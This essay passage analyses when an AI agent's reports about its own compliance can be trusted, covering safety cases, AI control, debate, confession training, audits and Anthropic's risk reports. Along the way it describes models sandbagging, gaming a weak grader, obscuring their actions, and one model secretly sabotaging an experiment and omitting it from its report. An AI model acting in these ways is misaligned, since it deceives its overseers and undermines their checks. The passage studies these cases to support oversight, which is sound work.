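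Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. In one example, which combines misalignment with misuse, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). For such cases, they recommend using the mitigations for each area involved. The same advice would suit a case that falls somewhere between a mistake and misalignment, such as Claude Mythos 5's convenient belief that it was in a simulation.

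They also consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. That may be right for harm to humanity as a whole, but a company worried about its customer database shouldn't adopt the same ranking, because a single careless command can wipe the database.

### Four arguments for safety

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including aviation and carmaking, later adopted it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to catastrophes caused by AI. In their version, the developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They describe four kinds of argument a developer could use.

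The *inability* argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the strategies the system or its users might try. It then designs easier stand-in tasks that the system would have to be able to do before it could carry out those strategies, and checks that the system can't do them.

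In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the system might be dangerous if unrestricted, but claims that it cannot cause a catastrophe under its restrictions. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause great harm despite its restrictions, but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a *deference* argument, AI advisors judge that another system is safe, and the developer shows that their judgment is at least as good as that of human decision-makers.

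The four arguments make very different demands on the executor, and so leave different roles for what it says about itself.

| Argument | Competence | Honesty | What a self-report could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Too low to cause a catastrophe | Not assumed, so the tests have to reveal abilities the system would hide | An admission of an ability, which testers can check |
| Control | Too low to defeat the restrictions | Not assumed | A lead for investigators, but no support for the argument |
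| Trustworthiness | High enough to behave as intended in unfamiliar situations | Required whenever overseers rely on its answers | Some support, once other evidence has established honesty |
| Deference | The advisor must judge at least as well as people do | The advisor must consistently give its best judgment | The advisor's statement is the main evidence |

Deference to an AI advisor comes closest to self-certification. The advisor may be a different system from the one it judges, but the developer still has to ask what share of dangers the advisor notices and what share of those it reports. If both systems had similar training, the advisor may overlook the same dangers as the system it judges.

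Trustworthiness is the hardest of the four to test. Clymer and colleagues note that real use may differ from the tests, and that a very rare input that never appears in testing might cause terrible behavior. They describe two possible solutions, and expect both to need fundamental research. The developer could argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity, and then show that it isn't waiting. Or the developer could argue that the system would represent internally whether an action is safe, and then show that it believes its actions are harmless.

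The argument from the system's beliefs works only if the system is competent. A maintenance agent that has mistaken a production machine for a staging one believes its change is harmless. Even a perfect method for reading its beliefs would find nothing wrong, and the customer would still lose the data.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference, as AI systems become more powerful. If they are right, the statements of AI systems will matter more as they become harder for people to check.

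### When incompetence is reassuring

An agent that can't reliably tell production from staging can't reliably certify its own compliance. But it is probably also bad at planning and hiding sabotage, so the same incompetence supports an inability argument.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model is unable to undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. The first supporting consideration it lists is the model's "limited reliability on complex tasks". A customer deciding whether to accept Opus 4.6's report on a long job would count the same unreliability as a reason to doubt that report.

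The inability argument fails if the system hides what it can do. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent could disable the gateway. It asks the agent to try on a copy, and the agent fails. If a capable agent would pretend to fail half the time, the chance that this one is capable is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

If a capable agent would always pretend, the failed attempt would leave the chance at 10%.

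Testers can reduce this dependence on the agent's cooperation. Clymer and colleagues require that the system still fail after further training on the task, for instance on examples of people doing it successfully, and they call failure after training on such examples strong evidence of inability. If this training brings out a hidden ability 95% of the time, a failure after it lowers the chance that the agent is capable to about 0.3%.

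This still assumes that the red team is competent. Clymer and colleagues think this assumption could be difficult to justify, because users may combine the model with other software in ways the red team never thought of. A red team needs only to be "sufficiently competitive" with the people and systems it imitates, but it has to show this even for strategies it didn't find.

An inability argument of this kind also provides little assurance against accidents. An agent that may be too weak to carry out a sabotage plan can still cause harm by mistake, for example by using one wrong address. A red team that lists only sabotage strategies would have no reason to include the guess that led to PocketOS losing its database.

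### AI control and the executor's assurances

*AI control* covers safety measures meant to work even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. People making a control argument assume that the system is hostile, whether or not they believe it is, so that their conclusion still holds if it turns out to be. A bank's rules on vault access similarly apply to employees whom nobody suspects. Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe, and that the restrictions must still stop them.

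If the executor may be hostile, its assurances are not evidence of compliance, because a hostile agent would give the same assurances as a loyal one. An admission of noncompliance would be useful, but the safety case cannot depend on getting one.

A control argument covers honest mistakes only for the harms it addresses, because a restriction that stops every deliberate attempt at a certain harm also stops accidental ones. For example, a company may show that no agent could copy its customer files out of the network, however hard it tried, without showing whether the agent will delete those files by accident.

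A control argument may depend on catching a hostile agent and removing it, so it may not limit the same harm when an honest agent causes it by mistake. Suppose a monitor blocks 90% of destructive commands, even when a hostile agent picks the ones most likely to get through, and the company permanently removes any agent caught acting deliberately. A hostile agent then gets an average of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, destructive commands through before the monitor catches it. An honest agent might send 40 destructive commands by mistake in 10,000 jobs. Each time the monitor blocks one, the company finds an innocent explanation and puts the agent back to work, so on average 4 of the 40 get through, 36 times as many as from the hostile agent.

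A company needs to know how often its agent makes mistakes and how many of them its monitor catches, regardless of what it has established about hostile agents. Mistakes may look different from sabotage, so a monitor tuned to detect concealment could miss an agent that openly explains why it is about to delete the wrong database. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, along with unauthorized actions and the pursuit of unapproved strategies.

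Control arguments also depend on conditions that may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

### An argument that rests on trained honesty

A 2025 paper by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, relies on the AI being honest, which control arguments avoid doing. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by reporting false results. The agent may be too capable for people to judge its answers directly, so the developer trains it through debate. A second AI system of similar ability looks for flaws in the agent's answers, and a judge decides which of them argued better. If a false claim is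 harder to defend than a true one, the agent will do best in training by being honest.

The safety case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, an agent that is good at debating is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the agent while it works.

In the terms used for the maintenance agent, this is an argument that *h* is high. The evidence is the agent's performance in debates and a theory of why dishonest debaters lose, since relying on the agent's own claim to be honest would be circular. With this evidence, the developer can give the agent's research reports some weight.

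A safety case that claims a model is mostly honest must also show that the project can tolerate the remaining dishonest answers. If 99% of 10,000 answers are honest, 100 are not. Those 100 may do little harm if they are scattered over a large research program, because other experiments will contradict them. But they could reverse the result of a crucial safety test if they all concern it. The developer therefore has to show that the project would survive the worst arrangement of 100 false answers, which is a much stronger claim than surviving 100 random ones.

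That is plausible for research that depends on thousands of small results. But a maintenance agent's single false claim that a machine is in staging can lead to the loss of a customer's data, so it isn't plausible there unless the company has backups that the agent can't touch.

Debate is also less effective against mistakes than against dishonesty. An opponent can expose an error only if it has better information or reasons better from the same information. Two systems that read the same outdated inventory will make the same mistake about the machine, so neither will expose it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call their argument a sketch because several of its steps depend on unsolved research problems, including how to ensure that training explores enough possible answers for honesty to be the winning strategy.

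### What Anthropic's risk reports take from the model

Anthropic has published full arguments of this kind about its own models. In the first, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, though not fully negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight main claims about misalignment.

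The eight claims depend to different degrees on what models write, though none rests on a model's word alone. Claim 8, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, mainly concerns what people might do to a model. The protection of the model weights, one of the safeguards the report describes, limits actions. Some of the evidence for claims 3 and 5 is closer to testimony. Claim 3, that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, rests partly on an alignment assessment that found none. Such an assessment studies what a model does and writes when it may suspect it is being tested. Claim 5, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment, relies partly on monitors that review transcripts, which can contain the model's own account of its actions.

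Much of the rest depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If that is true, a lack of warning signs is good evidence that little is wrong. But a model with such capabilities could be producing the clean record on which other claims depend. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes.

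So the argument rests mainly on a claim of inability, and such claims weaken as models improve. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed only that the model was not capable enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, not that it was unable to deceive. The company had, on rare occasions, seen earlier versions of the model actively obscure what they were doing.

The risk assessment relies most directly on a model's own statements in a section where Claude reviews the assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal documents, messages and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model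 noted its conflict of interest and called the section candid and largely faithful.

It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic called fair. The first was that one part of the assessment was more reassuring than the full record supported. The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment.

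The reviewer's praise is weak evidence because a misaligned model would have good reason to praise a report that cleared it. Its criticisms are more useful because staff can check them against the company's records, whatever the reviewer's motives. But a reviewer that wanted to seem independent might also offer a few moderate criticisms, so they don't show that it reported everything important. Relying on the review is a small-scale deference argument, but it lacks the demonstration that Clymer and colleagues require that the advisor is credible.

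The August report reflected some doubt about the cybersecurity incidents a month before Anthropic withdrew an explanation of them that relied on the models' stated beliefs. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the estimate to reflect its uncertainty.

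A company's risk report is also a self-report, and it can be wrong because of a simple mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that contractors used to rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since found no clearly concerning misuse, but it has revised its February assessment from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

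The METR reviews provide an outside check on some of these claims. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models automating research and development. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much greater access to non-public information, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the separate review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change any of its conclusions. A reviewer with only the company's report can check whether the argument follows from the evidence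 presented, but has little chance of discovering that the company overlooked fifty thousand people.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Some safety researchers think that the AI field uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the work that began with Clymer and colleagues to established practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Their main complaint is that AI developers make the case at the end, whereas engineers in other industries start it with the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

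Feakins and colleagues also object to details. One published argument about cyberattacks supports a claim with test results but doesn't explain why the results establish it. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning safety cases into hard standards where possible, although industries adopted safety cases partly to avoid rigid rules. The same paper recommends reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected that idea. They also warn that poorly made cases become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

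Advanced AI is new and, unlike an aircraft engine, might try to pass its tests, so it may need new safety arguments. On novelty, Feakins and colleagues answer that developers justify safety cases by their success in older industries. If none of the older techniques carry over, that justification disappears, and developers should simply say that they are presenting evidence at release. Feakins and colleagues accept that some techniques will not carry over. Formal mathematical methods, for example, already struggle with software much simpler than a large neural network.

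The critics seem clearly right about honest mistakes. Logging hazards, tracing each one to a safeguard and continuing to check after release are well suited to an agent that mistakes one machine for another. These steps are no less useful for AI, and the contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked are the kind of gap that a systematic hazard search is meant to find.

The answer is less clear for misalignment. There is more reason to require evidence from development, because tests at release are weakest against a system that can recognize them. A safety case built only on those tests might never have mentioned Anthropic's decision to leave exercises in accepting failure out of Mythos 5's final training.

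But the idea of *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions, carries over less easily. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that reduced a measure of scheming (covertly pursuing forbidden aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. When engineers reduce faults in a valve, the remaining faults are usually as easy to detect as the ones they removed, but the training method may have removed the clumsy cases of scheming and left the ones that are hardest to detect. The measured rate could then be too low, and the developer wouldn't know by how much. The critics observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, but a case about misalignment has to draw on both.

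### A safety case for the maintenance agent

A safety case for the maintenance agent can address error and intent separately while relying on the same gateway for both. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent has less than a 5% chance of permanently destroying customer data over the next 10,000 jobs.

For error, it can mostly use counts. The agent attempts 200 breaches by mistake, and 40 of them would destroy data. The log of past mistakes shows that the gateway misses about 1%, so an average of 0.4 destructive changes get through. The company can then restore the data from backups. It has tested this 60 times without a failure, so by the rule of three the failure rate is at most about 5%. That makes the chance of a permanent loss at most about

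40 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2%.

This calculation requires that a command which destroys the data cannot also destroy the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

Those figures can't be used to estimate the risk from a hostile agent, which would choose its commands and might go after the backups first. The company therefore sets the gateway to refuse any command it can't read, and keeps the backups under an account the agent can't use. It hires a red team that had no part in building these defenses and gives the team the complete design, both precautions that Shah and colleagues recommend for tests against misuse. The red team finds no way through in four weeks. The engineers can't turn this result into a failure rate, but they judge that a hostile agent would have at most a 10% chance of succeeding.

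Since 10% is above the limit, control alone isn't enough for the safety case. The company also has to make a modest trustworthiness argument that the agent is at most 20% likely to be hostile. The chance of deliberate destruction is then at most 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

| | Error | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most a 2% chance that mistakes destroy data permanently | At most a 2% chance that the agent tries to destroy data permanently and succeeds |
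| Evidence from development | Tests on jobs drawn from real work | The developer's account of how it trained the agent and what went wrong |
| Evidence before use | Log of blocked and missed mistakes, 60 restored backups | The red team's search, a review of every account the agent can use |
| Evidence during use | New mistakes, a daily forbidden command sent to a dummy machine | Logs the agent cannot edit, further red-team searches |
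| Role of the agent's reports | They help engineers find causes and repair damage sooner | None in the argument, though engineers follow up any admission |

The two branches add up to 4%. The company reserves the remaining percentage point for faults that would defeat both, such as a production server missing from the inventory. An engineer can test the intent branch by removing everything in it that the agent wrote. If the 20% figure depends on the agent's answers to questions about its own loyalty, the company needs other evidence for it.

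Suppose the company switches to the newer agent, which attempts only 32 breaches by mistake. If the same share would destroy data, the error branch falls from 2% to about 0.3%. But the newer agent is better at finding gaps, so the engineers raise their estimate of its chance of success against the defenses from 10% to 30%. The intent branch rises to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the company can no longer make a safety case for the newer agent, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

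## When a self-report can be relied on

In the maintenance agent's safety case, nothing the agent writes about itself counts as evidence of its loyalty. But a mathematician will accept a proof from someone she doesn't trust, because if every step is valid, the author's honesty and competence don't matter. Similarly, if an executor could prove its own compliance, the company could accept its self-certification without presuming that it was honest or competent. This is the most serious objection to the argument against self-certification, because such certificates exist in some fields.

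### Programs that arrive with a proof

An operating system's kernel, the most privileged part of a computer's software, sometimes has to run a program from an untrusted source. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that the program's author supply a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the method for host systems in general. The host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

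Suppose the policy lets a program read only the 100 entries of a certain table, numbered 0 to 99. For each instruction that reads entry *i*, the host records the condition that *i* must be between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that instruction. The program's author has to prove all these conditions. The proof is easy if the program tests whether *i* is in this range just before each read. A proof for a long program may be hard to find, but the host can check it mechanically by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

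An author who has made a mistake or is lying cannot supply a valid proof. If someone alters the program on its way to the host, the host derives its conditions from the altered version, so the original proof either fails or shows that the altered program is also safe.

Certifying algorithms apply the same idea to single answers. According to *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, by Mehlhorn and Schweitzer, such an algorithm accompanies each output with a witness, an easily verified proof that no bug has compromised it. The user can then rely on the answer without trusting the program that computed it.

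For example, the maintenance company might want to divide its servers into two groups and service one group at a time. Some pairs of servers back each other up, so the two servers in a pair must be in different groups. The company gives the agent a list of these pairs and asks for a division. If one exists, the agent can present it, and a short program can check every pair. If none exists, the agent can point to pairs on the list that rule it out, such as A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, and E and A. If A goes in the first group, B has to go in the second, C in the first, D in the second and E in the first. But E and A are a pair, so no division works.

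The servers and pairs form a graph that is not two-colorable, and the five pairs form an odd cycle. Every graph that isn't two-colorable contains an odd cycle, so a competent enough agent can always find one to serve as a witness. The company can confirm that no division exists by looking up these five pairs, even if the network has thousands of servers. If the agent had written only that it tried everything and found no division, the company would have had to take its word for it.

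### What the reader still has to trust

AI systems can also produce certificates of this kind for much harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step, so readers don't need to trust AlphaProof to accept the results.

They do need to trust Lean, and they need to read the statement that Lean checked. People translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. If a translation had contained a mistake, Lean would have correctly accepted a proof of a different theorem. The company in the server example likewise relies on the software that checks the pairs and on the list itself. If the list pairs two servers that don't back each other up, the odd cycle may prove nothing about the actual servers.

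The objection therefore shows that evidence from an executor can be more reliable than the executor. It doesn't apply to the statement "stayed in scope", which gives the reader no steps to check. The argument against self-certification still holds for reports that the reader accepts as testimony, and it is unclear how many compliance reports could be anything else.

### Why few operating bounds admit a proof

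The maintenance agent could write its changes as a script and attach a proof that the script contacts only the machines on a certain list. A checker could verify the proof before the script runs, which would be well worth doing for some jobs. But the proof would not show that the list is free of production machines. That depends on which machines the company uses to serve customers, which changes when staff promote a machine to production.

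The agent also rarely has a finished script. When it looks for a fault, a network with billions of parameters picks each command based on the result of the previous one. Nobody can yet prove that such a network will never pick a forbidden command.

Compliance is also hard to prove after the job, because a report of compliance claims that something did not happen. The agent can prove that it sent a command by producing a signed reply from the machine that received it, but no such document could show that it sent nothing else, as with the unlogged email in Zhao's example. A complete outside record could show this, but then the company would be relying on whatever keeps that record.

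*Remote attestation* partly addresses this problem by having something other than the executor produce the report. RFC 9334, an architecture document that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, describes how it works. A device, the attester, produces signed evidence about its own state, typically including cryptographic fingerprints of the software it has loaded. A verifier compares this evidence with reference values for approved software. A relying party, such as an office network, uses the result to decide whether to admit the device. Within the attester, the document distinguishes the environment that collects the evidence from the one that the evidence describes.

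Using a separate security chip to sign the report addresses the lying endpoint problem, because an infected laptop can't easily make the chip sign the fingerprint of software that the laptop isn't running. The laptop also can't replay last week's healthy answer if the verifier sends a new random number each time and requires the chip to include it.

Attestation could show that the approved version of the maintenance agent is running, with the company's logging software underneath it. This makes the log more credible. But the approved version is the one that mistakes production machines for staging machines, and attestation would not reveal that flaw.

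### Audits that make hiding expensive

Where no proof is available, the company can try to make the reports themselves more reliable, and it has to deal with honesty and competence separately. Audits with penalties act on honesty. Let *s* be what it costs the agent to admit a breach, for instance because the company marks the job as failed. If the agent hides the breach, an audit exposes it with probability *p*, and the agent then loses *F*. An agent that compares expected costs reports a breach it has noticed if

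*s* ≤ *pF*.

With *s* = 10 and *F* = 200, *p* must be at least 5%.

Suppose the maintenance agent, which notices 50 of its 200 breaches, has been reporting 30 of those 50. The company announces that it will audit a random 5% of jobs. The agent now has no reason to hide a breach it has noticed, so it reports all 50. It can't report the other 150, however large the penalty, because it hasn't noticed them. The audit finds about 5% of those, or 7 or 8.

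Even so few discoveries give the company a rough estimate of how many breaches its clean reports leave out. If the audit finds 8, the true number could plausibly be between about 70 and 315.

The condition also assumes that the agent is certain whether it committed a breach. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that it changed a production machine, its expected penalty for staying silent is a quarter of *pF*. At an audit rate of 5% that is 2.5, well below the 10 it would lose by speaking up, so it stays silent. To hear about such doubts, the company would have to audit 20% of jobs, quadruple the penalty for a concealed breach, or penalize raising a doubt less than admitting a breach.

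The agent is likely to lose more by admitting a serious breach than a minor one. If it would lose 100 by admitting to the loss of customer data, a 5% audit rate is too low for those breaches, and *p* has to be 50%. The company could audit half of the jobs that touch customer data and far fewer of the rest.

It is less obvious what could serve as *F* for an AI system. Auditors in Gujarat reported more pollution once their pay depended on accuracy, but an agent draws no pay and may keep no memory of its last job. In training, a developer can impose something like a penalty by giving a lower reward whenever a check exposes a false report. *s* and *F* are then differences in reward, and they work even if the agent fears nothing, because training makes low-scoring behavior rarer. But *p* becomes the chance that the developer catches a false report during training. If the developer can check only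 short and simple jobs, the model may learn to be honest only about those.

The company could also threaten to replace an agent or withdraw its permissions. This works only on an agent that tries to avoid those outcomes, and an agent that acts to avoid being replaced is worrying in itself. A contract that makes the developer pay for false reports may work better, because the developer has money to lose and can retrain the model.

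The company or the developer can lower *s* instead of raising *p* or *F*. If the agent loses nothing by admitting a breach, even rare audits with mild penalties satisfy the condition.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that does not penalize a model for admitting misbehavior. After the model answers a request, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, analyzes whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward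 for doing so, and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating on tests and making things up. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, *b*(1 − *ch*) in the notation used for the maintenance agent, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

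One experiment tested whether the method works with a weak grader. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the reward model that graded them was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this weakness, for example by writing "(12)" after a sentence in a chef's letter that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader became less accurate on texts that broke the rule. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

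Barak and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then gets more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might again fool the judge half the time. But describing the trick is easy, and the judge can confirm it by looking where the model points. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, an honest confession gets more reward on average than a denial.

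The calculation depends on admissions being easier to verify than denials are to fake. That is plausible for a planted word count. But when a model has done something subtle in a long piece of work, a judge who can't find the problem alone may give full marks to a confession that lists only trivial faults. As models get better at predicting what their judges will miss, the advantage of honesty could shrink.

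The failures that OpenAI examined support the distinction between competence and honesty. In almost all of them, the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't realized that it had made a mistake. Neither confession training nor an audit can do much about such failures. It also isn't clear how much dishonesty there was to remove, because the tests were designed to tempt the model to misbehave in its answers, not to lie in its confessions. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, the main change was that the model more often admitted outright to failures it would previously have called uncertain. This makes the confessions more useful to readers, though the change may come from more thorough self-examination as much as from greater honesty.

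Results also varied between tests. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. A company that received such a confession would know that the answers were wrong but might attribute them to incompetence.

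Other researchers have worked with models that do lie when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li et al. (2026) trained models to admit their own factual errors, then gave them hidden objectives and interrogated them. They scored the interrogations from 0 (no hidden objectives found) to 1 (all found, with no false alarms). Interrogations of the untrained model scored 0, and those of the trained models scored 0.98. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise a flag while misbehaving, which cut the share of runs where GPT-4.1 did undetected harm from 56% to 6%.

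Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in 2026 that the training method Li et al. used to increase candor can also cause models to make more factual mistakes. For the maintenance agent, this would mean a higher *h* but more breaches, and perhaps a lower *c*.

A confession is also limited by the questions asked. Barak and colleagues expect that a model may answer those honestly and leave out what its developers did not know to ask about. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was helping to run, secretly replaced values the experiment depended on with zeros, and let the run appear successful. The model left this out of its ordinary report and disclosed it only when asked directly to attest to what it had done.

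### Agents that predict their own failure

Since honest agents still miss their own errors, some researchers are trying to train competence directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. Let *x* be the stated probability, and let *Y* be 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. For each step the agent receives a reward of

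1 − (*x* − *Y*)².

This scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If the true chance of success is 30%, an agent that states 30% scores 0.79 on average, while one that states 90% scores 0.43. The agent doesn't need to know the true chance, because training on many outcomes pushes it toward the estimate with the highest average score.

The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded at about 20% of its household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Before training, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success was 42 percentage points. Four variants of the training reduced the gap to 5 to 12 points without making the agent worse at its tasks.

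Much of that improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the agent had largely learned that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated its average success rate would have almost no gap, but its statements would never distinguish one job from another. The first three steps provide better evidence. Among the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

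Hathidara then found that training made the agent better at predicting which tasks it would fail, even at its first step, before it had received any feedback. The agent made several attempts at each task, some of which succeeded, but it did not become detectably better at telling the successful attempts at a task from the failed ones. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it improved at this in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole task.

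This is a serious limitation for compliance reports. An agent trained like this might warn the company that it often goes wrong on jobs involving shared database servers, and the company could give those jobs to an engineer. But a compliance report concerns one job, and the agent might be equally confident whether it changed the right server or the wrong one. Hathidara's main results come from a small model, so larger ones may do better.

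A separate model can also estimate whether an agent succeeded. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to do this from the probabilities of the words an agent produced throughout a job. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reduced the gap between confidence and success from 66 points to 3, but the ability to tell successes from failures hardly improved, rising from 0.61 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On short factual questions, that score rose more, from 0.66 to 0.75. In both studies, correcting an agent's general overconfidence was easier than finding the particular jobs that had gone wrong.

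### Alarms and clearances

A company can use a report as an *alarm*, by acting when the agent admits a breach, or as a *clearance*, by skipping other checks when the agent reports none. The same agent's reports can be good for one use and nearly useless for the other. Suppose the maintenance agent notices 50 of its 200 breaches and reports 30 of those, and also raises 20 false alarms in the 9,800 jobs without a breach.

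| Report | Jobs with a breach | Jobs without a breach | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits a breach | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Clean | 170 | 9,780 | 1.71% |
| All jobs | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

An admission raises the chance of a breach from 2% to 60%, so an engineer should look at the job at once. A clean report barely changes that chance. If *f* is the share of breach-free jobs in which the agent raises a false alarm, an admission multiplies the odds of a breach by *ch*/*f*, which here is about 75. A clean report multiplies them by (1 − *ch*)/(1 − *f*), about 0.85. An admission can therefore be informative even when *ch* is low, provided *f* is much lower still, but a clean report is informative only when *ch* is close to 1.

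An agent's alarms can also supply information that a gateway or an audit lacks. The agent that emptied a live database in July 2026 reported the loss within minutes, whereas a random audit of 5% of jobs would probably have skipped that job. An agent may also be able to explain that it changed a production machine because two machines had similar names, while a log might show only the change. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has access to its internal activations from when it was working, including any reasoning it never wrote down, though they have yet to measure how much this improves confessions. An agent that almost changes the wrong machine and then stops has committed no breach for an auditor to find, but if it reports the near miss, engineers can rename the machine before another agent confuses the two.

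If the company responds to each alarm by giving the agent wider access to repair the damage, an agent seeking that access has a reason to invent a breach. Pausing the job and calling an engineer is safer.

Whether a clean report can replace a check depends on what a missed breach would cost. Suppose an engineer's check costs $5 and a missed breach costs $1,000 on average. If 2% of jobs have a breach, an unchecked job has an expected cost of $20, so the company should check every job. If the agent is perfectly honest but notices only a quarter of its breaches, the expected cost after a clean report is about $15, and checking is still worthwhile. If the agent also compares its work with the inventory and so notices 87.5% of its breaches, the expected cost after a clean report falls to about $2.50, and the company can skip the check. If a missed breach costs $10,000 instead, that figure rises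 to about $25, and the engineer should check the job.

These calculations are only as accurate as the values of *c* and *h*, which the company has to measure by auditing similar jobs. They also assume that the agent's breaches are mistakes. An agent waiting for one valuable opportunity to breach deliberately could build up an excellent record first.

The company has to keep auditing jobs with clean reports, however good the agent's record becomes. A hidden breach always comes with a clean report, so if these audits stopped, *p* would be zero for every breach the agent chose to hide, and an agent that compares costs would start hiding them again. With *s* at 10 and *F* at 200, the company has to audit one clean report in twenty.
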